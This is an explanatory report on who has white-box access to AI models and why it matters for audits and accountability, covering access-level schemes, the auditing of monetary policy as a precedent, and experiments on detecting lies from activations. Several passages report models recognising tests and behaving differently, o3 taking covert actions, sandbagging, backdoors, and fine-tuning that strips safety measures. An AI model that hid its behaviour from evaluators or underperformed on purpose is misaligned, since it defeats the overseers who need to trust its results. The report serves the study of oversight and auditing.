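# White-box access to AI systems: who can inspect a model's internals, and what that means for public accountability

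## What white-box access is and who has it today

White-box access to an AI model is the ability to read the numbers that make it up, watch what it computes on a given input, and change the numbers or the computation to see what happens. The term comes from software testing, where a black-box tester runs a program and checks the results, while a white-box tester reads the code. Anyone with a web browser can question a leading chatbot, but usually only staff of the company that built it have white-box access to the most capable models.

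Courts, legislatures, regulators and the press can hold a developer to account only with the evidence they can get. Some of the evidence about why a model behaved as it did is in the model's internals, and if nobody outside the company can inspect them, these bodies have to rely on what the company tells them.

### What a model consists of

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights. Training starts the weights at random values and adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own computers with nobody watching, copy it, and train it further on examples of their choosing, which is called fine-tuning. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and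 colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

When a user types a question, the program cuts the text into short pieces, turns each piece into a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes new numbers to the next. These intermediate values, called activations, differ with every input. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next piece of text. The program converts the scores into probabilities, picks a piece, and repeats the process. Someone who can read activations can train a probe, a small classifier that detects some property of what the model is processing. Being able to overwrite activations as well makes it possible to steer the model by strengthening or suppressing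 something it represents.

The gradient ∂L/∂x measures how fast L changes as x changes by a tiny amount. Here L is any quantity a researcher cares about, such as the probability that the model gives a forbidden answer, and x is any number in the model or its input. Developers train models by following gradients with respect to the weights. An auditor can instead hold the weights fixed and use gradients with respect to the input to find which changes to a prompt would increase L fastest. For image models, this search finds failures far more effectively than trial and error. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some methods that don't use gradients are competitive against language models.

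Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often hide or summarise it. Reading the unedited version helps evaluators tell whether a model could not do a task or declined to. But the chain of thought is also generated by the model, and language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

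Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain medicine is safe with alcohol, and it confidently gives a false yes. The user wants to find out whether the model has internal information that contradicts this answer, but can only rephrase the question. Someone who can see the probabilities can check whether "no" was nearly as likely as "yes". Someone who can read the activations can train a probe on many replies already labeled as honest or lying, then apply it to this one. Someone who can also change the activations can steer the model along the direction the probe found and see whether the answer flips.

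*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how well detectors can tell lies from honest replies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights each. The detectors were given the reply text alone, then the word probabilities as well, then the hidden layers one after another, working back from the output. They had between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters and were trained on 100 to 3,000 queries per model. A detector that succeeds using the hidden layers shows that activations differ between lies and honest replies, but whether the model "knows" it is lying is a further question. The experiment was possible because the developers of these four models had published the weights. With a closed model, an ordinary outsider gets the reply text and perhaps some probabilities, but no hidden layers.

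### The kinds of access

Most of this literature uses terms from Casper and colleagues. Black-box access lets a person design inputs and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, for instance the output probabilities, some activations, or the vectors that represent the words of the prompt. White-box access is complete and includes the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune.

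Outside-the-box access covers information about a model, such as its training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. It varies independently of the other types of access. An auditor might read every internal document but only be able to use the model through a chat window, and someone who downloads a model's weights may never see its training data.

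Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, the form of grey-box access closest to full white-box access. An outsider submits whatever analysis they like, and the developer runs it on the real model without handing over the weights. The outsider cannot copy the model but can, in principle, do everything else a white-box auditor does, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (working out which internal computations produce a behaviour). Casper and colleagues describe designing an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for this as an open area of research.

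The boundaries between black-, grey- and white-box access vary slightly between papers, which matters when a company announces that it has granted "grey-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class them as "outside-the-box" access. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. That paper also classes unedited chain of thought as black-box access, presumably because it is output. Since ordinary users often cannot see it, it makes more sense to treat it as a partial view of the model's internals.

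### How access narrowed, and the idea of structured access

For a long time, the question of who could inspect a model rarely came up. Casper and colleagues note that most academic work on evaluating AI systems used models whose parameters, data and methods were public. That changed with the language models OpenAI built around 2020. The company trained GPT-2 in a range of sizes and at first released only the smaller ones, reasoning that they would write less convincing fake news. It did not release copies of GPT-3. Approved users reached the model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the company's servers.

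Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named this second approach and gave it a theory. He treats a trained model as both information, a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool. A developer who shares the file has permanently shared both. A developer who keeps the file and lets people use the tool can set rules on who uses it and for what, watch for violations, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Structured access therefore needs to limit how people use the model and also stop them from modifying or reproducing it, since a user who can retrain the model can remove the limits on use.

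Shevlane did not think that selective publication could achieve what structured access does. Microsoft researchers who worried about the offensive output of their chatbot DialoGPT published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, and then they could do anything with it. Shevlane also did not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, because a smaller model is worse at both harmful and harmless tasks, and anyone who has it can alter it.

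Structured access was meant to allow for inspection. Shevlane suggested that outside researchers could upload an interpretability tool for the developer to run on the private model and send back the results, or that approved researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. He left open how much access a developer could allow before revealing too much.

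*Structured Access* (2022) acknowledges that its scheme concentrates power in the developer, who has a commercial interest in the outcome and may answer to nobody for its decisions. It responds that governments can regulate the terms, and could even require a minimum level of access for outside researchers who run interpretability tests. It adds that open release spreads the freedom to use a model but doesn't give people a collective say in how anyone uses it. The response is sound, but it depends on governments actually setting those terms. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) was still recommending that academia and industry develop standard protocols for such access.

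Meanwhile, developers have become more guarded. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) attributes this to competition, since companies that want to keep an advantage disclose less about their data and model architectures. Informal access also seems to have tightened. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum essay from mid-2026, recall that around 2023 outside researchers could get a key to the base version of GPT-4 more or less by asking. One adds that access to any unreleased model is now much harder to get and may need government approval. Nobody in the thread documents these claims.

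Some developers continued to publish their models' weights. Vadlamani and colleagues give Llama 4, Qwen and DeepSeek as examples of at least partial openness. Anyone with enough computing power has white-box access to these open-weight models without a contract or permission, and most published research on model internals depends on this. Releasing the weights does not automatically provide outside-the-box access.

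### Access levels AL1 to AL3

By 2025 regulators had begun to ask for outside testing without specifying how much access testers should have. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but leaves the word largely undefined. Charnock and colleagues tried to define it. They consider the depth of model access, the information that comes with it and the time allowed separately, then combine them into three levels, each including the ones before it.

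| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; versions saved during training; a version without harmlessness training; unedited chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom objective; full access to the safety filters |
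| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt; tools the model can use; the developer's statements about its internal tests; design and performance of the safety filters | Deployment settings; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
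| Standard in the EU Code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

AL1 is nominally black-box but gives evaluators far more access than the public gets. They can use a version of the model without harmlessness training and turn off its filters, which lets them measure what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 might suit minor updates or low-risk models, AL2 a significant jump in capability, and AL3 a step change or a case where the release decision depends on the results. They also doubt that a developer can make up for limits on one dimension of access by granting more of another. For example, a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, is very hard to find without access to the model's internals, even for an evaluator who has read the full training data.

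The paper matches its levels to the EU standards by interpreting a document that it concedes can be read in other ways, and it relies on what companies had made public. Evaluators commonly had about a week, so actual practice often fell short of even the first column. In January 2026, the paper concluded that developers could offer AL2 immediately. It did not conclude the same about AL3, because it found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box methods on a closed model.

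### Who can do what now

Vadlamani and colleagues describe the typical pattern. A developer's internal teams have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, regulators and government agencies have grey-box or white-box access, and academics, civil society groups and users have black-box access. This is a useful outline of the roles, but it is not a survey of actual arrangements, and it overstates governments' access. In the United States, government testing of frontier models relies on a voluntary framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 and had still not published in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

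Evaluators working with a developer's consent have mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outside tests often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that most third-party evaluations have not covered developers' live internal systems. This began to change in October and November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Even the broader agreement, Anthropic's, excludes access to the model's architecture, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

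Academics can examine every parameter of an open-weight model, but they can query a closed one only through the same interface as any other customer, unless they have a special arrangement. The public has less access, and sometimes none. *Model access for third-parties* reports that, in late June 2026, the strongest models inside the leading companies were not for sale to the public.

A handful of outside bodies do most of the work that the rest of this subject turns on:

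- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own and assesses how developers manage the risks.
- Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.
- Transluce is a research lab that builds tools for examining models and looks for gaps in the tests that developers run on their own systems.
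- Goodfire is an interpretability company, so its work depends directly on access to a model's internals. At OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its researchers will analyse models while they are still in training.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced models and the safeguards around them.
- The US CAISI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It now has the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

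The American centre is much weaker than its British counterpart. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British body's budget, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In November 2026 it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

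## The arguments for and against opening a model's internals to outsiders

Much of the case for letting outsiders examine AI models rests on accountability, a word people also use for openness, integrity and good service. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, defines the word more narrowly so that an observer can check whether a given arrangement counts. He describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

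### How officials answer for their conduct

Under Bovens's definition, a ministry that publishes its files is transparent, but publication alone isn't accountability because nobody in particular has to read them. Consulting citizens before a decision doesn't count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. The obligation can be formal, as when a minister has to report to parliament, or informal, as with press conferences. Officials can also impose it on themselves by commissioning a voluntary audit.

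Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of punishment. Bovens thinks it does, since otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" because ombudsmen in many countries can't formally punish anyone and still get redress, and because bad publicity can end a career. The body that investigates need not be the one that acts. For example, audit offices expose waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

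Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced allegations of nepotism and corruption. She had to appear before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice, and the publicity ruined her public image. Bovens counts at least five kinds of forum to which someone in her position may be accountable: political forums (voters, parliaments and increasingly the media), courts, auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and interest groups or clients. They want different information and apply different standards, which burdens officials, and an official who satisfies one forum may still have to answer to another.

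None of these forums could read an official's mind. They worked from documents, accounts and witnesses, and inferred motives from those.

### Where the developer of a closed model has no forum

An AI system can't easily be the actor in this accountability relationship. A customer can ask a chatbot why it recommended refusing a loan, but language models' explanations of their decisions are unreliable, and fines and dismissal don't work as penalties for a program. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition of accountability to AI by having the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer. It adds a final stage in which the developer updates the system to protect people from future harm.

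More than one party may be responsible. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands" in large public organisations, where so many people handle a decision that outsiders can't tell who contributed what. The same applies to a decision that depends on one company's training data, another's model and a bank's settings. Courts often avoid the problem by treating an organisation as a single actor, and they can do the same with a developer.

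Developers already publish system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks, but they largely decide what to include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that these reports often omit the methods of outside tests and sometimes don't name the testers. System cards are also addressed to the general public, so nobody in particular has the job of questioning them.

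The gap is widest when a legislature or court wants to ask questions. A legislature can summon an AI company's executives and a court can hear a case against it, as with any other company. But if a committee asks why a closed model gave dangerous advice, it gets only an explanation based on the company's own inspection. A court trying an official can call the official's colleagues, but nobody independent can testify about the model's activations unless the developer has given them access.

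Kun also thinks neither the market nor the law is yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable. Makers of Wi-Fi equipment submit to compatibility testing because customers won't buy devices that don't work with the ones they already own, and car companies accept vehicle inspections because the law requires them.

The position of a closed model is therefore almost the reverse of an official's. Many people could observe the official's conduct, but nobody could examine the official's thoughts. Every number in a model's computations can be examined, but usually only by the company that sells the model, which has a stake in the result. Each user sees the model's conduct only in their own private conversations.

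Outsiders can put the same question to a model thousands of times, changing one word at a time, which they could never do with officials. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur compare this with testing a firm's human recruiters for discrimination. The auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and ask them to rate a set of applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

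### A precedent in the auditing of monetary policy

Some expert work by public officials is also partly closed to auditors. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of the US Congress, has audited the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, since 1978, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 115-318*. But the U.S. Code excludes "deliberations, decisions, or actions on monetary policy matters" from these audits, along with dealings with foreign central banks and transactions that the Fed's interest-rate committee directs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2014) explains that the GAO can look for waste, fraud and abuse anywhere in the Fed but effectively cannot judge whether a policy decision made economic sense.

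One reason not to audit the Fed's policy decisions is to protect its independence. Another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* reports that most economists think the Fed makes better policy when it is free from political pressure. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, warned that GAO audits of policy would "politicize" it. *Is the Fed Audited?*, published by the St. Louis Fed, one of the system's regional banks, adds that auditors have clear standards for financial statements but none for policy decisions.

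The Fed still answers to several outside bodies. It must report to Congress and testify there twice a year. According to the Federal Reserve, an outside auditor checks its board's financial statements every year, and Congress and the public receive the results. After the financial crisis, Congress also had the GAO audit the Fed's emergency activities. *Central Bank Undersight* (Levin and Skinner, 2024) accepts that Congress meant to insulate monetary policy from political interference, but argues that Congress still has a constitutional obligation to oversee the Fed effectively.

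This precedent only partly supports a developer's case for keeping its model's internals closed. Congress set the limits on what GAO auditors may see in a public statute and can change them, whereas the developer of a closed model sets the limits itself, usually in a confidential contract. The Fed's secrecy is also meant to keep politicians from influencing interest rates, which has little to do with a company's wish to stay ahead of competitors.

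The St. Louis Fed's point about standards applies better to AI. Brundage and colleagues concede that there are no agreed detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI systems. An auditor who found a suspicious pattern in a model's activations would have no accepted threshold for calling it a failure.

### How much can an auditor learn from the outside?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. Training data can't show how a system behaves, because the same data can produce many different models depending on the starting weights, the training method and other choices. The same is true of source code and architecture. Only the trained model gives evidence about the particular system that people will use. Cen and Alur compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component.

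Cen and Alur see practical benefits in the crash test. It reveals little about how the company built the product, an auditor can run the same test on models with quite different designs, and it can cover situations that haven't yet arisen. It can't show what the developer intended or whether the developer took proper care. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave "reactions" five times the weight of "likes". The company's own data scientists found that posts attracting the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, and the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it.

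One way to decide how much further access an auditor needs is to treat the audit as a statistical hypothesis test. Let f be the system and g(f) a measure of how far it exceeds a legal limit, so the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. For a hiring tool, g(f) could be the difference between its selection rates for men and women, minus the largest difference allowed. The auditor starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

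Suppose the law allows the selection rates for men and women to differ by up to 5 percentage points, and the auditor has records for 50 men and 50 women. The tool selected 15 of the men (30%) and 11 of the women (22%), a difference of 8 points. With so few records, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 9 points, so the auditor can't show that the tool breaks the law or that it obeys it. The tool therefore passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if the law presumes non-compliance.

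The choice of presumption also affects whether a company wants to cooperate. A company has a strong reason to hand over more records if it is presumed not to comply, but gains nothing by doing so if it is presumed to comply. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, calls for "statistically significant" results without saying which presumption applies. Cen and Alur point out that a statistical test can reject a presumption but never confirm it. So under a presumption of compliance, no amount of data would give a fair tool a statistically significant pass.

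Casper and colleagues are more doubtful about what black-box tests can show. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss unusual failures such as backdoors. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying flaw. A tool may also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased.

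In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They conclude that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had so that readers can interpret the results.

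### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues turn this idea into a scale. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas the levels AL1 to AL3 described earlier rank only what an evaluator can see. Their proposal covers whole companies because a correct finding about one system can mislead people about the company. For example, an audit might clear the public chatbot while the company runs a riskier internal version with fewer safeguards. The company might also add a tool or relax a filter a week later, which would make the finding out of date even though the model hadn't changed.

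| Level | Duration | Access to models | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with chain of thought, logits and control over safety filters | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
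| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment settings, with tamper-evident records | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The cost figures are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. So even this ambitious plan, whose many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, didn't ask companies to give outsiders full white-box access immediately. Under this plan, auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 still have to assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

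### Evaluation awareness and the rule of equal access

In 2024, Cen and Alur wrote that AI has an advantage over human recruiters because its black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". This assumption is reasonable for a program that scores CVs, but much less safe for recent language models, which sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Cen and Alur left the problem of making audits manipulation-proof to future work, but they were thinking of manipulation by companies.

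*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a joint statement by Apollo Research and AVERI, the auditing research group where Brundage works, makes evaluation awareness the main argument for deeper access. System cards for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all report reasoning text in which the model speculates that it is being tested. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions more often when researchers removed this kind of reasoning, 24.2% of the time compared with 13.2%. Anthropic has also found internal signs of evaluation awareness in cases where the model's reasoning text didn't mention it. An outsider who can read the chain of thought but not the activations would miss those cases.

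Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It wants evaluators to get unedited chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If there is reason to suspect awareness or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), it says they should also get activations by default. Some developers steer their models during internal tests so that a test seems more like real use, and Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same.

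The last request is part of a general rule that a company's outside evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what its own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The rule works well in a field that changes every few months because the company's own practice sets the minimum, so regulators don't have to list the techniques that count as state of the art. The company has to justify any exception, as it would under a presumption of non-compliance.

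However, under this rule a developer that rarely looks inside its models would have to give outsiders very little access, and a careful developer could cut its obligations by doing less. Outsiders would also have to know what the internal team had used. A fixed minimum, such as the list Apollo Research gives, would limit these problems, so the rule works better alongside that list than alone.

The evidence supports some of these requests more strongly than others. The o3 experiment required researchers to edit the model's reasoning text, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow, but it didn't require access to activations. The case for access to activations depends mostly on experiments that Anthropic ran on its own models. Apollo Research has an interest in the outcome, since it tests models for the leading developers and would be one of the evaluators to gain access. Independent support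 for the argument would therefore be valuable, though Apollo's interest is no reason to dismiss it.

### Theft, trade secrets and privacy

A thief who obtains a model's weights can keep the model for good and remove its safeguards. Every extra person with access to the file adds to the risk, and a foreign government may be willing to spend heavily to recruit one of them. This is a strong objection to sending auditors copies of the weights, but a much weaker one to letting them run approved experiments on the developer's own servers. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored company devices, work on the developer's premises and legal liability for leaks.

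Outside inspection might also reduce the risk of theft. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen, and that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its stored weights exposed. An auditor with access to internal systems could find that weakness. It is harder to establish whether full white-box work on the largest models can be made secure. Apollo Research briefly argues that it can if developers build the right infrastructure, but leaves the technical details to other researchers.

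Outside access can also expose trade secrets, and this risk doesn't always increase with the depth of access to the model. Cen and Alur think the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. An auditor who reads a company's training notes could therefore do more commercial harm than one who records activations for a few thousand prompts. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another.

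Companies in other industries routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers. In mergers, lawyers set up "clean teams", whose members see a competitor's confidential data but stay out of decisions where it could give their own side an advantage. AI developers could also divide an audit so that no single person sees all the confidential details. Brundage and colleagues add that secrecy is itself a reason for auditing. If a company has good grounds for not publishing the details, someone independent has to check them on the public's behalf.

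The risk to privacy depends mainly on which records the auditors see. Activations from prompts the auditors wrote themselves reveal nothing about what customers typed. Conversation logs and training data can contain a great deal of personal information, and European data protection law requires any processing of it to be necessary and proportionate. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against access to logs and training data than against access to the model's internals. Auditors who inspect the internals would still need confidentiality rules, because a model can sometimes reproduce fragments of its training data.

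### Is it enough to judge conduct?

Courts and parliaments have always judged officials without seeing inside their heads, so it may seem odd to ask for more from a machine. For some questions, a system's behavior is enough. Local Law 144 concerns how a hiring tool affects different groups, and Cen and Alur doubt that an auditor needs more than black-box access to measure this.

But accountability forums have always considered what officials were thinking. Much of US law takes intent into account when assigning blame, and judges and juries infer it from letters, witnesses and their own experience of how people behave. That experience is a poor guide to a language model. Judging by conduct also assumes that conduct in front of the forum is typical. Officials can also behave better when watched, but they have to keep it up for years among colleagues who may talk, whereas a model only has to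 do so during a test, which may be easy to recognise.

The old limit was also practical, since the people judging Cresson had no way to read her thoughts. Outsiders could inspect a model's internals, although the results need careful interpretation. The obstacles are mostly the developer's property rights and security concerns.

### Access without publication or consequences

Some critics of current arrangements would say that access alone achieves little. An evaluator might see everything, sign a confidentiality agreement and report only to the company. In Bovens's terms, the company would have informed someone, but nobody else could hear the evaluator's judgement and the company would face no consequences from it. Kun writes that "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

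Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so an evaluator who publishes an embarrassing finding may not be invited back. Financial auditing has had a similar problem, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients.

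Bovens's account also suggests a solution. Audit offices usually can't punish anyone either, but their reports matter because parliament reads them and can act. Evaluators could play the same part if their findings reached a body with power over the developer, even if some technical details stayed secret. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public. They also want payment to be independent of the result. A non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, would check the auditors' work, with the power to withdraw their accreditation.

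A company could still refuse to show auditors what they ask for. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors already do. This puts pressure on the company only if its regulator, customers or the press can read about the refusal.

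## Experiments on what deeper access lets an auditor find

A developer's refusal to open a model matters to the public only if auditors would have found something inside that they couldn't find from outside. Researchers can measure how much inside access helps when they already know the right answer. Some collect a model's replies and label each one as honest or a lie. Others deliberately train a flaw into a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

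### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues treat access as one of three budgets that limit an auditor, whereas arguments about audits tend to consider access alone. The other two are data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can make, and computing power, which they measure by the size of the auditor's detector. The detector is a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and predicts the answer to the audit question. Goyal and colleagues train and test it at every combination of the three budgets and keep the best result for each.

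P(ℓ, n, p) denotes that result, where ℓ is the access level, n the number of queries and p the number of parameters in the detector. Combinations with the same P form a level curve, like a line of equal height on a map. If one curve joins a point with deep access and few queries to a point with shallow access and many queries, an auditor could accept either, and the slope of the curve shows how many extra queries make up for shallower access. If the curve runs parallel to the n-axis, extra queries do not change the result.

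Access increases in the steps described earlier, from the model's answer alone to its hidden layers. At each step, the researchers freeze what the detector has already learned and add a block to handle the new information. They repeat every combination 64 times with different random draws.

The exercise needs full access and known correct answers, so its purpose is to work out in advance what a given kind of audit requires. P is also only a lower bound, because a better detector might achieve more with the same budgets.

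### Estimating unfairness and catching falsified answers

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for their fairness test. Each takes five numbers, one of which marks membership of a group, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The detector had to estimate the fairness gap

Δ = |average prediction for one group − average prediction for the other|

from between 4 and 100 queries. They scored it by its average error, so an error of 0.05 means the estimate was off by 5 percentage points.

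Deeper access to the classifier reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the detector had at least 10,000 parameters, and a larger detector reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's answers, so the auditor needs only those answers, and the main difficulty is getting enough of them. An auditor with hiring records for only 100 applicants would not gain more records by reading the tool's hidden layers. The result fits Cen and Alur's view that auditors can measure a hiring tool's effect on different groups from outside, though Cen is an author of both papers.

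Access matters much more when the developer may be cheating. In another test, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reports the classifier's response to a different input than the auditor sent. The substitute was the nearest input on which the classifier gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. The detector received the auditor's query and the reported response, and had to determine whether they matched.

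This detector's AUROC is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen falsified response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.0. With only the yes-or-no answer, the detector stayed at about 0.50 however much data and computing power it had, because a bare "yes" looks the same from an honest developer and a dishonest one. To tell them apart, the detector would have had to learn the classifier itself.

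Adding the raw score behind the answer raised AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added 0.06 and the middle one almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Together these gains bring the average to about 0.7, which includes detectors trained on a single query per classifier that stayed close to chance. Using more than about 100 queries made little difference.

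The simulated developer lies only about the answer, and the activations it hands over are real but come from the wrong input. A real developer could also falsify the activations. Goyal and colleagues think that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping an answer, provided the auditor's detector is good enough to notice. They did not test a developer who runs a different, better-behaved model and hands over its genuine activations.

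### Lie detection and the exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on Liars' Bench, Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues' public collection of honest and lying replies by open-weight models. In its simplest setting, the model is told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a statement is true. The collection includes only statements that the model answered correctly under at least four neutral prompts, so a wrong answer under the instruction to deceive counts as a lie and not a mistake. When Llama was told to deceive a user about whether Bishkek is a city, it replied that Bishkek is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine.

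Each of the four models has about 450 statements and a little over 5,000 transcripts. The detector sees the user's question and the reply but not the instruction, and no statement appears in both its training and test data. The average results across the four models, with the largest detector, are:

| What the detector sees | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
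| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The number of transcripts increases from left to right along each row, and access increases down each column. Without hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raises AUROC from 0.73 to 0.90. Access to one hidden layer helps more, raising AUROC to 0.92 with only 100 transcripts. If AUROC without hidden layers kept rising at the last measured rate, about 0.018 per doubling of transcripts, an auditor would need roughly 6,500 transcripts to reach 0.92. The true number is probably higher, because the gains were already shrinking. With one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, an auditor reaches 0.98.

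Within the measured range, more transcripts can make up for small differences in access. About 800 transcripts with word probabilities do as well as 3,000 with the reply text alone. Six hidden layers with 560 transcripts match one layer with 3,000, although by then the remaining improvement is tiny. Computing power is a poor substitute for access or transcripts, since a detector 25 times larger gained at most 0.035.

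Results vary widely between models, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer reach 0.98, while 3,000 without it reach 0.88. For Mistral, 100 with the layer reach 0.85 and 3,000 without it reach 0.88, and about 900 without it are as good as 100 with it. For Gemma, the two are nearly tied at 0.93. An access rule based on Qwen would therefore require more access than an audit of Mistral needs, and one based on Mistral would require too little for an audit of Qwen.

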